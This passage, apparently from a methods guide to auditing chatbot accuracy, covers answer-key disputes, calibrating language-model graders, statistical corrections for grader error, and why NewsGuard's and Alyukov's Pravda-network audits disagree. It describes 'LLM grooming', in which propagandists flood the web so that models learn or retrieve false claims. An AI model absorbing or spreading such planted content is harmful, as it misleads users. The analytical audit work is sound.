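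A critic could accept every answer in the key and still object to the questions. One question asks what share of households with children have at least one child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The key gives less than 1%, citing government data. Someone worried about children who go hungry at any point in a year would ask a different question and get a higher figure. Just Facts could reply that its question has a definite answer and that politicians have greatly overstated child hunger. Both can be right, because they disagree about which measure matters.

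The comparison between left and right also assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard. If the questions about the left's falsehoods were harder, a chatbot with no political slant would fail more of them. Grok did better on those questions than on the others, which is evidence that difficulty isn't the full explanation. But its results can't show which chatbot is neutral, because that depends on how hard each set would be for a neutral one.

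The answer key is easier to dispute on a follow-up question that wasn't among the 100. Just Facts asked Claude whether the total death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials was higher among people who took the vaccines or the placebos. Claude chose the vaccines, and Just Facts marked this as a falsehood from the right. Just Facts' correct answer was "about the same", because the rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude's answer matches the numbers if it is read literally, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that two rates are the same, especially when only about 0.1% of each group died. Just Facts has a good reason for its answer too, since a reader could easily take "vaccine" to mean that the vaccines caused deaths.

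Anyone can verify some of the findings, whatever their politics and whether or not they accept the answer key. For example, 104 of the 419 sources the chatbots cited were web pages that didn't exist.

Four academics reviewed the study favourably, and one of those quoted wrote that the left-wing bias of most language models "is real". Approval from reviewers who expected the opposite result would be more persuasive. NewsGuard and Full Fact also choose their own claims and write their own answer keys, so their audits would benefit from the same kind of review. However, answers about invented events are harder to dispute than answers about policy statistics.

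An auditor of political claims could ask people from two opposing camps to write half the questions each and to review the whole answer key independently. Questions they can't agree on can stay in the test if the auditor reports them separately. If they dispute 10 of 100 answers, the failure rate could move by up to 10 points depending on who is right, and readers should see that range next to the headline rate.

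## Using a language model as the grader

Checking answers by hand limits the size of an audit. In the EBU study, a single answer could take several hours to check. Many auditors therefore use a grader model, a language model that grades answers in place of a person. Forum AI did this in its May 2026 audit, in which four chatbots gave more than 12,500 answers containing about 190,000 factual claims. At five minutes a claim, a person would need about 16,000 hours to check them all.

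Grader models are also fast. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* points out that millions of people turn to chatbots within hours of a crisis, when a panel of experts would hardly have started work.

### Setting up a grader model

The auditor writes a prompt that contains the user's question, the chatbot's answer, the rubric and the possible verdicts. The grader also needs something to check the answer against. An answer key works well for stable facts, while web search lets the grader check claims that nobody anticipated. Graders often split each answer into claims before checking it. For questions about news, the prompt should include the date of the answer, so that the grader doesn't penalise the chatbot for missing later events.

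To calibrate the grader, the auditor then has experts grade a batch of answers with the same rubric, and revises the grader's instructions wherever its verdicts differ from theirs. The auditor tests the final version on fresh answers, as in the pilot of a rubric.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall et al., 2026) shows how much calibration can matter. Forum AI's calibrated grader agreed well with experts about which cited sources were bad (a kappa of 0.79), while two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics without seeing any expert grades scored only 0.30 and 0.03. But Forum AI counted all commercial content as a bad source, which the agents had no way of knowing, so part of the gap reflects different definitions rather than worse judgement.

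### What Forum AI tested and found

For the audit described in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), Forum AI took 1,500 prompts from places such as Reddit and social media. Experts wrote another 750 to probe weaknesses, and language models generated 885 to fill gaps. The company put these prompts to GPT-5.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 through their programming interfaces, with web search available.

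Forum AI used grader models to judge the answers, although its announcement calls them "expert-judged". Experts wrote the standards and graded about 2,500 items for calibration and testing. The graders ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies under test. The factuality grader could search the web and was supposed to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it.

| Chatbot | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Claims marked false |
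|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

*Results for all topics, from Wilde and colleagues.*

On election questions, nearly 52% of Grok's answers had a factual error, according to The Star, compared with nearly 36% for all the chatbots combined. The headline figure of 90% for election answers also counts partisan lean and bad sourcing, and it is hard to reconstruct from the published rates. Across all topics, about 30% of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer had more than one of these flaws, only about 70% of answers would be flawed. For the election figure to reach 90%, at least 54% of election answers must have had a bias or sourcing problem but no factual error. Neither the announcement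 nor the white paper gives separate election figures for those two flaws.

### How well the grader matched the experts

Forum AI announced that its graders reached 86% agreement with expert consensus, which matches the white paper's figure for neutrality. For factual claims, the grader agreed with the experts' final verdict only 74% of the time.

The experts also disagreed about factual claims. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 on the test set, far below Forum AI's target of 0.67. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in how strict the experts were. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. A senior expert settled such cases, so the judgments the grader was meant to match partly reflected one person's view of how strict to be.

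When the grader and the experts disagreed, the grader was often too strict. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the grader had marked false and the experts had marked true, and found that in 60% of cases the grader was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. Including the flags that experts had agreed with, Forum AI considers about 85% of the grader's flags correct or defensible. But a defensible flag may mark a claim that is ambiguous rather than false, and the 85% share would probably be lower in ordinary answers, where real errors are rarer than in the test set.

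Goldfarb and colleagues describe factual accuracy as "at an earlier stage of validation" than sourcing and neutrality. The news coverage reported the 36% figure without that caution.

Forum AI publishes its validation method but not its test prompts, because companies could train their chatbots on them. It also keeps the full neutrality rules private. Anthropic told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that it would "welcome the opportunity to review the underlying data". The request is reasonable, since a company needs to see the errors to contest or fix them. Forum AI replaces about 500 prompts a month, so it could publish the retired ones with the answers, verdicts and evidence, and keep the current ones secret.

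### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the measured failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of flawed answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Suppose both are 90% and 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed. The grader flags 45 of the 50 flawed answers and, by mistake, 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged answers are sound. The measured failure rate is 14%, although the true rate is 5%.

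In general:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from the study of medical screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%.

The same grader would report a true failure rate of 1% as 10.8%, 20% as 26%, and 50% as 50%. Like errors in the answer key, its mistakes matter most when failures are rare, and they shrink the measured gaps between chatbots, in this case by a fifth.

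Applied to Forum AI's figures, the formula gives an impossible error rate for Claude of −45%. The published test results imply that the factuality grader caught about 77% of false claims and passed about 73% of sound ones. A grader with those rates would flag more than a quarter of all claims even if every one were true, but in the audit it flagged only 4.3% of Claude's. The test claims were probably much harder to judge than typical ones, so we can't use the test to estimate how accurate the grader was in the audit.

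Even a small false-alarm rate matters when one claim judged wrong is enough to fail a whole answer. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it will fail about 16% of flawless answers with 17 claims and a larger share of longer ones.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from answers that people have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

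[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *p* is the apparent rate among *n* machine-graded answers, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. People graded *m*₀ answers as sound and *m*₁ as flawed. The table applies this to the example, where the true rate is 5%.

| Grading | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 machine grades, grader's accuracy known exactly | ±2.7 points |
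| 1,000 machine grades, accuracy estimated from 100 sound and 100 flawed answers | ±7.5 points |
| Unlimited machine grades, same 200 answers | ±7.0 points |
| 1,000 machine grades, accuracy estimated from 172 sound and 28 flawed answers | ±6.0 points |
| 200 random answers graded by people, no grader model | ±3.0 points |

Uncertainty about the grader nearly triples the margin of error, and collecting more machine grades hardly reduces that uncertainty. Most of it comes from the grader's specificity, because nearly all the answers are sound. In the fourth row, people therefore grade a larger share of sound answers, following a rule from Lee, Zeng and colleagues. Even with this change, the auditor would do better to ignore the grader and have people grade 200 random answers.

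Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when using a machine grader is better than relying on human grades alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and machine grades are unlimited, the corrected rate is better than one from the same number of human grades alone only when the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 5%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 96%. If both are below about 85%, human grades alone are always better. The researchers tested seven graders on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human grading. A grader was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

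*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applies the correction in practice. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The researchers resampled both the papers and these two accuracy figures 10,000 times to get intervals for the corrected rates. They acknowledge that the method assumes the same accuracy across all 65,704 pairs.

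### When accuracy differs between chatbots or topics

That assumption is risky when an audit ranks chatbots. In an invented example, two chatbots each fail 10% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of their flawed answers. But it passes 95% of the first chatbot's sound answers and only 85% of the second's, perhaps because the second's writing is more complicated. The apparent failure rates are 13.5% and 22.5%. If the auditor corrects both with the average specificity of 90%, they become 4.4% and 15.6%. The correction widens the gap from 9 percentage points to about 11, even though the true failure rates are equal.

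*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a grader's quality can differ between the models it grades. The study compared two small models on exam questions and measured each grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. In mathematics, one grader scored 0.64 on the first model's answers and 0.67 on the second's. In biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. Applying the same correction to both models can then lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better, as happened in the study's harder case.

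A grader's accuracy can also vary by topic. Forum AI found errors in 26% of answers to its stable "evergreen" prompts and 44% of answers about breaking news, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Chatbots probably do make more mistakes about breaking news, but a grader may also raise more false alarms there. The white paper doesn't report the grader's accuracy separately by topic or chatbot, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from false alarms.

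### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The grader model grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the auditor uses the sample to measure how far the machine's failure rate is off:

estimated rate = machine rate for all answers + (human rate − machine rate in the sample)

In an invented example, a model grader fails 14% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 400 of those answers, it fails 15% and human graders fail 6%. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 14% + (6% − 15%) = 5%.

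With a poor grader, this simple version can be less precise than the human grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the machine grades count:

estimated rate = human rate + λ × (machine rate for all answers − machine rate in the sample)

The auditor chooses λ (lambda) to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ to 0 leaves the grader out, and setting it to 1 gives the simple version. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity and a true rate of flawed answers near 5%, the best value is about 0.3, so the estimate is 6% + 0.3 × (14% − 15%) = 5.7%. The 400 human grades are then about as informative as 530 would be on their own. If half the answers were flawed, the same 400 grades would be as informative as more than 1,000.

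Prediction-powered inference needs a human-graded sample from the audit itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the sample's failure rate differs from the full set's, as it might if the sample came from last year's audit. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. But an auditor who can have people grade a random sample of each chatbot's answers should usually prefer PPI++. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable when graders were poor or treated two models differently.

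### Style, family and recent events

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that grader models are useful but far from interchangeable with experts. In Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale*, only two of 13 models reached 80% accuracy at listing the sourced statements in news stories, which is easier than deciding whether those statements are true. PulseAugur's *LLM-as-a-Judge evaluations flawed, new study finds* summarises an analysis of 21 graders and more than 541,000 judgements. Simple agreement consistently made the graders look better than kappa did. Some graders gave the same grades when asked again but strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so consistency doesn't show that a grader is fair.

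Asking the grader how sure it is won't solve the problem. The company Lenz asked five models with web search to judge assertions. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, yet the verdict depended heavily on which model gave it.

Length and style can also influence grades. This is especially worrying for news because Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried errors. An auditor can test a grader for this bias by rewriting 50 answers in a plainer style, without changing any facts, and counting how many verdicts change.

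A grader may also favour models from its own family, or make the same factual mistakes. ChatGPT had by far the fewest errors in Forum AI's audit, and the factuality grader ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that had written ChatGPT's answers. That doesn't prove favouritism. Gardner's audit also found ChatGPT much more accurate than Claude on voting questions, and a grader that searches the web can correct some of its own mistakes. In Fiedler's biology results, a grader from Google's Gemma family struggled with an older Gemma model's answers, but so did a grader from Mistral, so family bias may not be the cause. Forum AI could settle the question by regrading a sample with another company's model and having people check the answers that the two graders scored differently.

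Claims about recent events are also hard to grade. A grader without web search has no information about events after its training, so it may mark true news as false. With web search, it may find the same bad pages as the chatbot, such as *The Telegraph*'s story about the Chinese cargo plane.

The evidence here is indirect because it comes from chatbots answering questions, not grading answers. Their high multiple-choice scores in the test by Suzgun and colleagues suggest that a grader can confirm many plain facts within hours. But the same chatbots did much worse on questions with false premises, and a grader has to spot false statements.

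### When machine grading is good enough

A mediocre grader is good enough if an auditor only wants a list of suspicious answers for people to check. Before publishing a failure rate that depends on the grader, the auditor should be able to answer yes to these questions. The numbers in them are rough guides.

1. Do experts agree with one another when they use the rubric? If alpha is below 0.667, rewrite the rubric before automating it.
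2. Have people graded answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged?
3. Are false alarms much rarer than real errors? If 5% of answers are flawed, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of sound answers is usable, but one that wrongly flags 10% isn't.
4. Does every chatbot or topic with its own published rate have its own random sample of human grades? About 200 answers each is a reasonable start.
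5. Does a grader from another company put the chatbots in the same order?
6. Do people check claims about events from the past few days?
7. Did the grader's model and instructions stay the same throughout? After any change, repeat the calibration and regrade the earlier answers.
8. Does the published margin of error include the uncertainty about the grader?
9. Has a person confirmed every error that the auditor attributes to a named chatbot?

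## Finding out why two audits disagree

When two audits report very different failure rates, it is more useful to work out how many percentage points each difference in method accounts for than to blame the other auditor's method, as auditors tend to do. This takes up to five steps, starting with the one that requires the least work.

1. Compare the target quantities. For each audit, write down the chatbots, the users and their questions, the unit, the definition of failure and the date. If these differ, both results may be right.
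2. Restrict both audits to what they share. Recalculate each failure rate using only the chatbots, dates and prompt types that appear in both.
3. Use one denominator. Treat non-responses the same way in both audits, and count either claims or whole answers.
4. Exchange transcripts and regrade them. Raters apply both rubrics to a random sample of each audit's answers, without seeing the original grades.
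5. Rerun a shared set of prompts. Put both auditors' prompts to the same chatbots on the same day.

An outsider can do the first three steps if the auditors have published enough detail. The last two usually need the auditors' cooperation.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people visit its sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the articles were meant for chatbots.

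In October 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Chatbots supported the false claims in 5% of answers and linked to the network in 8%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and six others | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Date of test | Not stated; published in March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
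| Prompts | 15 claims, each with a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt | 13 neutral prompts, five of them on claims named in NewsGuard's report |
| Times asked | Once | Eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern |
| What counted as failure | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 of 450 (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 of 450 (12%) | 34 of 416 (8%) |

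*NewsGuard's number of failures comes from its published rate of 33.55%.*

Chance can't easily explain the 28.5-point gap. Random error would be largest if all the chatbots in an audit failed on the same claims. Even then, the standard errors would be about 12 points for NewsGuard's rate and 6 points for the other, and the gap would be about twice the standard error of the difference. The actual standard errors must be smaller, because some claims tripped up only some of the chatbots. For example, four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

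### The critics' objections

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard's audit in their paper and in an Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. Some of their objections could explain why the two audits disagree, while others concern how to interpret the 33% figure.

They complained that NewsGuard had published neither its full set of prompts nor a coding scheme, and had refused to give journalists the prompts. NewsGuard's report does define its three grades, but it quotes only three of the 45 prompts and names only five of the 15 claims. Withholding the rest doesn't raise the failure rate, but without it other people can't find out why the rate was high.

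Another objection was that NewsGuard asked only about the network's claims, while people ask chatbots about many other topics. Like Google's objection to NPR's audit, this limits what the 33% shows about ordinary use. But it can't explain the gap, because the critics' own 13 prompts were also all about pro-Kremlin claims.

Obscurity alone is unlikely to have produced NewsGuard's result, though the critics also called its prompts obscure. Five of the critics' own prompts concerned details too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked. Even if all 21 failures they found came from the 160 answers to those five prompts, the failure rate for obscure claims would be only 13%.

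Their objection to the wording of the prompts is much stronger. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign, while all of theirs were neutral.

The last objection, about grading, differs between the paper and the opinion piece. In the paper, Alyukov and colleagues write that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But under NewsGuard's rubric, an answer that classifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk. In the opinion piece, the objection is that NewsGuard failed answers for urging caution about unverified claims. This is closer to the rubric, under which an answer fails if it repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution".

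### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard argues in its FAQ that a different result weeks or months later isn't evidence of a flawed audit. It says that chatbots start citing debunks as these appear, that answers vary with the user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations, and that companies keep updating their models. NewsGuard also says it has given researchers "fresher" false claims and prompts on request. Those would be useful for a new test, but not for regrading the answers from March.

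The argument about timing is weaker for this audit than for NewsGuard's monthly rounds, because some of the claims dated back to 2022. Timing could still matter a lot for the five claims that both audits tested, because NewsGuard's report identified all five as false and a chatbot with web search could have found that report by 22 April.

Location probably explains little of the disagreement. Alyukov and colleagues found no clear difference between Manchester and Bern in how often chatbots supported false claims, although answers in Manchester linked to Russian state-controlled sources less often. The model version may matter more. In a small additional test in Britain, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of answers, while Grok-2, the version used in the main study, never did.

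NewsGuard's own retest suggests that results can change quickly. Its May 2025 figure of 24% for the network's falsehoods includes non-responses, so the comparable figure for March is 52%, not 33%. The rate fell by more than half in about two months, although NewsGuard doesn't say whether it used the same claims both times.

### How much of the gap the public record explains

The first step of the procedure shows that the two audits set out to measure different things. NewsGuard measured how often ten chatbots repeated false claims in response to an equal mix of neutral, leading and malign prompts. Alyukov and colleagues measured how often four chatbots confirmed false claims when asked neutrally. As the earlier discussion of prompt weights showed, a difference like this alone can multiply a failure rate.

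The second step is to restrict both audits to neutral prompts, but NewsGuard hasn't published a rate for those. The nearest figure is in *Fact check*, a DW article by Walter and Muros (2025). NewsGuard told them that neutral or leading prompts had produced a wrong answer "in around 16% of all cases". If "all cases" means all 450 answers, about 72 of the 300 answers to neutral and leading prompts were wrong, or 24%, and the malign prompts would have produced wrong answers 53% of the time. If it means only those 300 answers, the rates would be 16% and 69%. Leaving out the malign prompts therefore removes between 10 and 18 points of the gap.

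We can't compare the audits on only the four chatbots they share, because NewsGuard didn't publish results for each chatbot. It reported only that there were 151 false answers in total and that each of the ten chatbots had repeated at least one falsehood, so the failure rate for those four could be anywhere from about 2% to 81%. The choice of chatbots could easily affect an audit's results. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims in the later audit, and Pulse Z reports that when *The Washington Post* ran its own test, Copilot agreed with a made-up story while ChatGPT did better.

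The third step changes nothing here, since both headline figures are shares of all prompts, answered or not. Dividing by answered prompts would raise NewsGuard's rate to 41% (151 of 368), but Alyukov and colleagues didn't record non-responses separately, so their audit has no matching figure.

For the fourth step, their appendix allows a rough regrading of some answers. Of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, four supported the false claim, ten described conflicting reports, and ten called the claim unverified, often with advice to be cautious. Nine associated the claim with outlets or campaigns that spread disinformation, and one identified Pravda as such an outlet. Some of the 20 answers that described conflicting reports or called the claim unverified might fail under NewsGuard's rubric. If all 20 failed, the total would rise from 21 to 41, or 10% of answers. The 382 answers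 without a link may contain more cases like these.

The next table combines these adjustments. Its last row is based on a made-up assumption that leading prompts failed three times as often as neutral ones.

| Comparison | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 34% | 5% | 28.5 points |
| Without malign prompts | 16% or 24% | 5% | 11 or 19 points |
| Also counting all 20 cautious answers as failures | 16% or 24% | 10% | 6 or 14 points |
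| Also without leading prompts, on the invented assumption | 8% or 12% | 10% | −2 or 2 points |

Prompts and grading could therefore account for the whole gap. The assumption is plausible, since in NewsGuard's 2026 test Le Chat repeated one false claim after neutral English prompts and six after leading ones. But only the effect of the malign prompts has any support in the published figures for this audit. The different chatbots, the debunks that appeared in the meantime and the ten claims that NewsGuard hasn't named could each explain part of the rest of the gap.

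The shares of answers with a link to the Pravda network, 12% and 8%, are much closer than the failure rates, which suggests that prompts and grading mattered more than what the chatbots found online. This is weak evidence, because two of NewsGuard's chatbots never cite sources, and Alyukov and colleagues asked for a list of sources, which may have produced links that a chatbot wouldn't otherwise have shown.

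Nobody has carried out the fifth step. The two audits tested five of the same claims, but this wasn't a rerun because the prompts differed. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", a leading question about Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots it tested repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no".

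A rerun would use NewsGuard's 45 prompts and the critics' 13 on the same chatbots in the same week. It couldn't reproduce the chatbots of early 2025 or the web pages they found. But if the two sets of prompts still gave very different failure rates, that would suggest the prompts helped cause the original gap. If the rates were similar, the auditors would have to look more closely at the chatbots, the timing and the grading.

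The critics have published the materials needed to replicate their study, so a regrade of the existing answers can start there, with NewsGuard applying its own rubric. Regrading NewsGuard's 450 answers would require NewsGuard to release them. If it worries that developers would train their chatbots on its prompts, it could share a random sample of about 100 answers in confidence.

### Other audits of Russian propaganda

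In ISD's October 2025 study, 18% of the 300 answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. Maristany de las Casas measured citations, not falsehoods, so an answer that cited the state broadcaster RT and said nothing false would still count. The 18% is therefore comparable to the 12% and 8% for links to the Pravda network, not to the two audits' 33% and 5%, even though it falls about halfway between them.

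ISD counted links to many kinds of Russian source, and only two links in its whole study went to the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Russian state-controlled outlets in 38 of their 416 answers (9%), and nearly all of those links were to Pravda sites. All their prompts were neutral, and ISD's rate for neutral prompts was similar, at 11%. The studies probably found different sources because they asked different questions. ISD asked about broad subjects that many news outlets cover, such as the obstacles to peace, while Alyukov and colleagues asked about particular stories that may have appeared only on pro-Kremlin sites.

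*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found about 130 disinformation sources in chatbots' answers about Russia and Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. This total counts sources, and one answer can contain many, so comparing it with ISD's two links may overstate how much worse the result is.

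Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher who commented on NPR's test, has also audited some of the same chatbots using claims similar to NewsGuard's. NPR reports that he found "a similar range of failure rates" but gives no figures. It also reports that his working paper found chatbots less accurate when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

How similar two audits' failure rates look may depend on how serious an error must be to count as a failure. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, which fits NPR's description of other research by Wack and colleagues, tested four models on 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. The models rejected the story in 81% of 2,268 answers and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true. The failure rate is 3% if only repeated falsehoods count, close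 to the 5% from NewsGuard's critics, but 19% if everything short of a rejection counts, nearer to the quarter that NPR and NewsGuard reported in 2026.

The same study supports NewsGuard's point about timing. Models rejected 93% of stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to reject, but some models also repeated vocabulary from the published corrections.

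*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) gives more support to the critics. Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, not explaining how the questions were written and ignoring important sources of random error. Their software samples documented propaganda and news items, then generates questions from them. Across five models, they found much less propaganda than the earlier small studies suggested, especially in answers to questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. Because they also counted answers that gave only the Kremlin's perspective, their rates aren't directly comparable with NewsGuard's.

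### Why chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard and its critics also disagree about why chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. NewsGuard blames "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that large language models (LLMs) learn them in training or find them when they search. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids. The two failure rates can't show which explanation is right, because either cause could lead chatbots to repeat a third of the claims or a twentieth.

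The critics' main evidence is that chatbots linked to the network only when asked about obscure claims. If grooming worked, they argue, the links would appear in answers about well-known claims too. But well-known claims also have the most debunks, which could outweigh the effect of grooming. Grooming and data voids can overlap, since a propagandist who publishes hundreds of pages on a subject nobody else covers is exploiting a data void. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out this strategy, but they think it unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind instead of concentrating on neglected subjects.

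More recently, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found some of the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. This makes it plausible that models learned from the content, but doesn't show that it changed their answers. An auditor could learn more by giving the same model the same prompts with web search on and off. False answers that disappeared without search would probably have come from pages the chatbot found, while any that remained would more likely have come from training.

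### Dividing a gap between prompts and rubrics

Two auditors who have regraded each other's answers can calculate how much of the gap between their failure rates comes from their rubrics. In this invented example, audit A reports a failure rate of 30% and audit B reports 6%, a gap of 24 points. The other two figures in the table come from regrading.

| | A's rubric | B's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to A's prompts | 30% | 16% |
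| Answers to B's prompts | 12% | 6% |

The auditors can get from A's result to B's by switching to B's prompts first and then to B's rubric, or in the reverse order.

| Order | Points due to prompts | Points due to rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Switch prompts first | 30 − 12 = 18 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Switch rubrics first | 16 − 6 = 10 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| **Average** | **14** | **10** |

The order matters because A's prompts produce more flawed answers, so more answers get different grades under the two rubrics. Switching rubrics lowers the failure rate by 14 points for A's prompts but by only 6 for B's. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the results from both, which assigns 14 points to the prompts and 10 to the rubrics. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

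The auditors should publish all four failure rates as well as the average. Otherwise, an auditor who wanted to blame the prompts could report only the first order and attribute three-quarters of the gap to them. The four rates also show that B's rubric roughly halves the failure rate for either set of prompts, which may be easier to remember than a difference in percentage points.

In this calculation, "prompts" includes every difference in how the auditors collected their answers. If A tested in March and B in October, the 14 points include any changes in the chatbots between those months. Rerunning both sets of prompts on the same chatbots removes that problem. The auditors can also treat the choice of chatbots as a third factor, but then they need eight failure rates instead of four and must average over six orders.

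The estimated effect of the rubrics is usually more precise than that of the prompts. Both rubrics grade the same answers, so an unusually hard claim affects both rates, while the two auditors' prompts may cover different claims. The auditors can use a clustered bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals for both estimates.

Only two of the four rates exist for the Pravda audits, NewsGuard's 34% and the critics' 5%. Regrading each audit's answers with the other's rubric would supply the missing two.

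Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and other fields have shared data in this way, giving many teams the same dataset and the same question. The teams often reached different results because they made different but defensible choices in their analysis.

To do the same for chatbots, an organiser could give several auditors the same few hundred transcripts and ask each for a failure rate. Any differences between the rates would have to come from the rubrics, answer keys, raters and rules for counting. In a second round, each auditor could write its own prompts for the same list of claims, which would show how much the wording adds to those differences.

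### More claims, more repeats or more raters

Auditors who plan a new test to settle a disagreement also have to decide how to spend their budget. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of test scores, can help. It splits the random error in a result into variance components, one for each source of variation. In a simple audit of one chatbot, with one prompt per claim, the formula is

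variance of the failure rate = V(claims) / *c* + V(repeats) / (*c* × *k*) + V(raters) / *r*

Here *c* is the number of claims, *k* is the number of times the auditor asks about each one, and *r* is the number of raters. Every rater grades every answer, and the auditor averages their failure rates. V(claims) measures how much the failure rate differs between claims, V(repeats) how much answers to the same prompt vary, and V(raters) how much raters differ in strictness. The standard error is the square root of the total. A full analysis adds terms for combinations, such as a rater who is strict only about certain claims.

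Copilot's links to the Pravda network are a real example. Finding a link takes almost no judgement, so the raters' component is close to zero. Alyukov and colleagues gave Copilot 13 prompts eight times each. It linked to the network in every answer to three prompts, half the answers to a fourth, and none of the answers to the other nine. That is 28 of 104 answers, or 27%.

The variance among answers to the same prompt, V(repeats), averages 0.022. The variance among the 13 prompts' rates is 0.192, but that includes a little of the variation between repeats. Subtracting 0.022 / 8 leaves 0.190 for V(claims), if we treat each prompt as a separate claim. The standard error is then √(0.190/13 + 0.022/104), or about 12 percentage points.

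If the researchers had asked each of the 13 prompts only once, the standard error would have been about 13 points, so the other 91 answers reduced it by about one point. If they had asked Copilot 104 different prompts once each, the standard error would have been about 4.5 points. These figures treat the 13 prompts as a random sample, which they weren't, and the variation between repeats includes any effect of location. But neither problem is likely to reverse such a large advantage from using more prompts.

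Raters matter more when grading takes judgement. The next table uses invented components of 0.10 for claims, 0.06 for repeats and 0.0025 for raters. The rater component means that a typical rater's failure rate is about 5 points above or below the average rater's.

| Design | Variance from claims | Variance from repeats | Variance from raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 claims, 3 repeats, 2 raters | 0.0067 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 9.6 points |
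| Twice as many claims | 0.0033 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 7.2 points |
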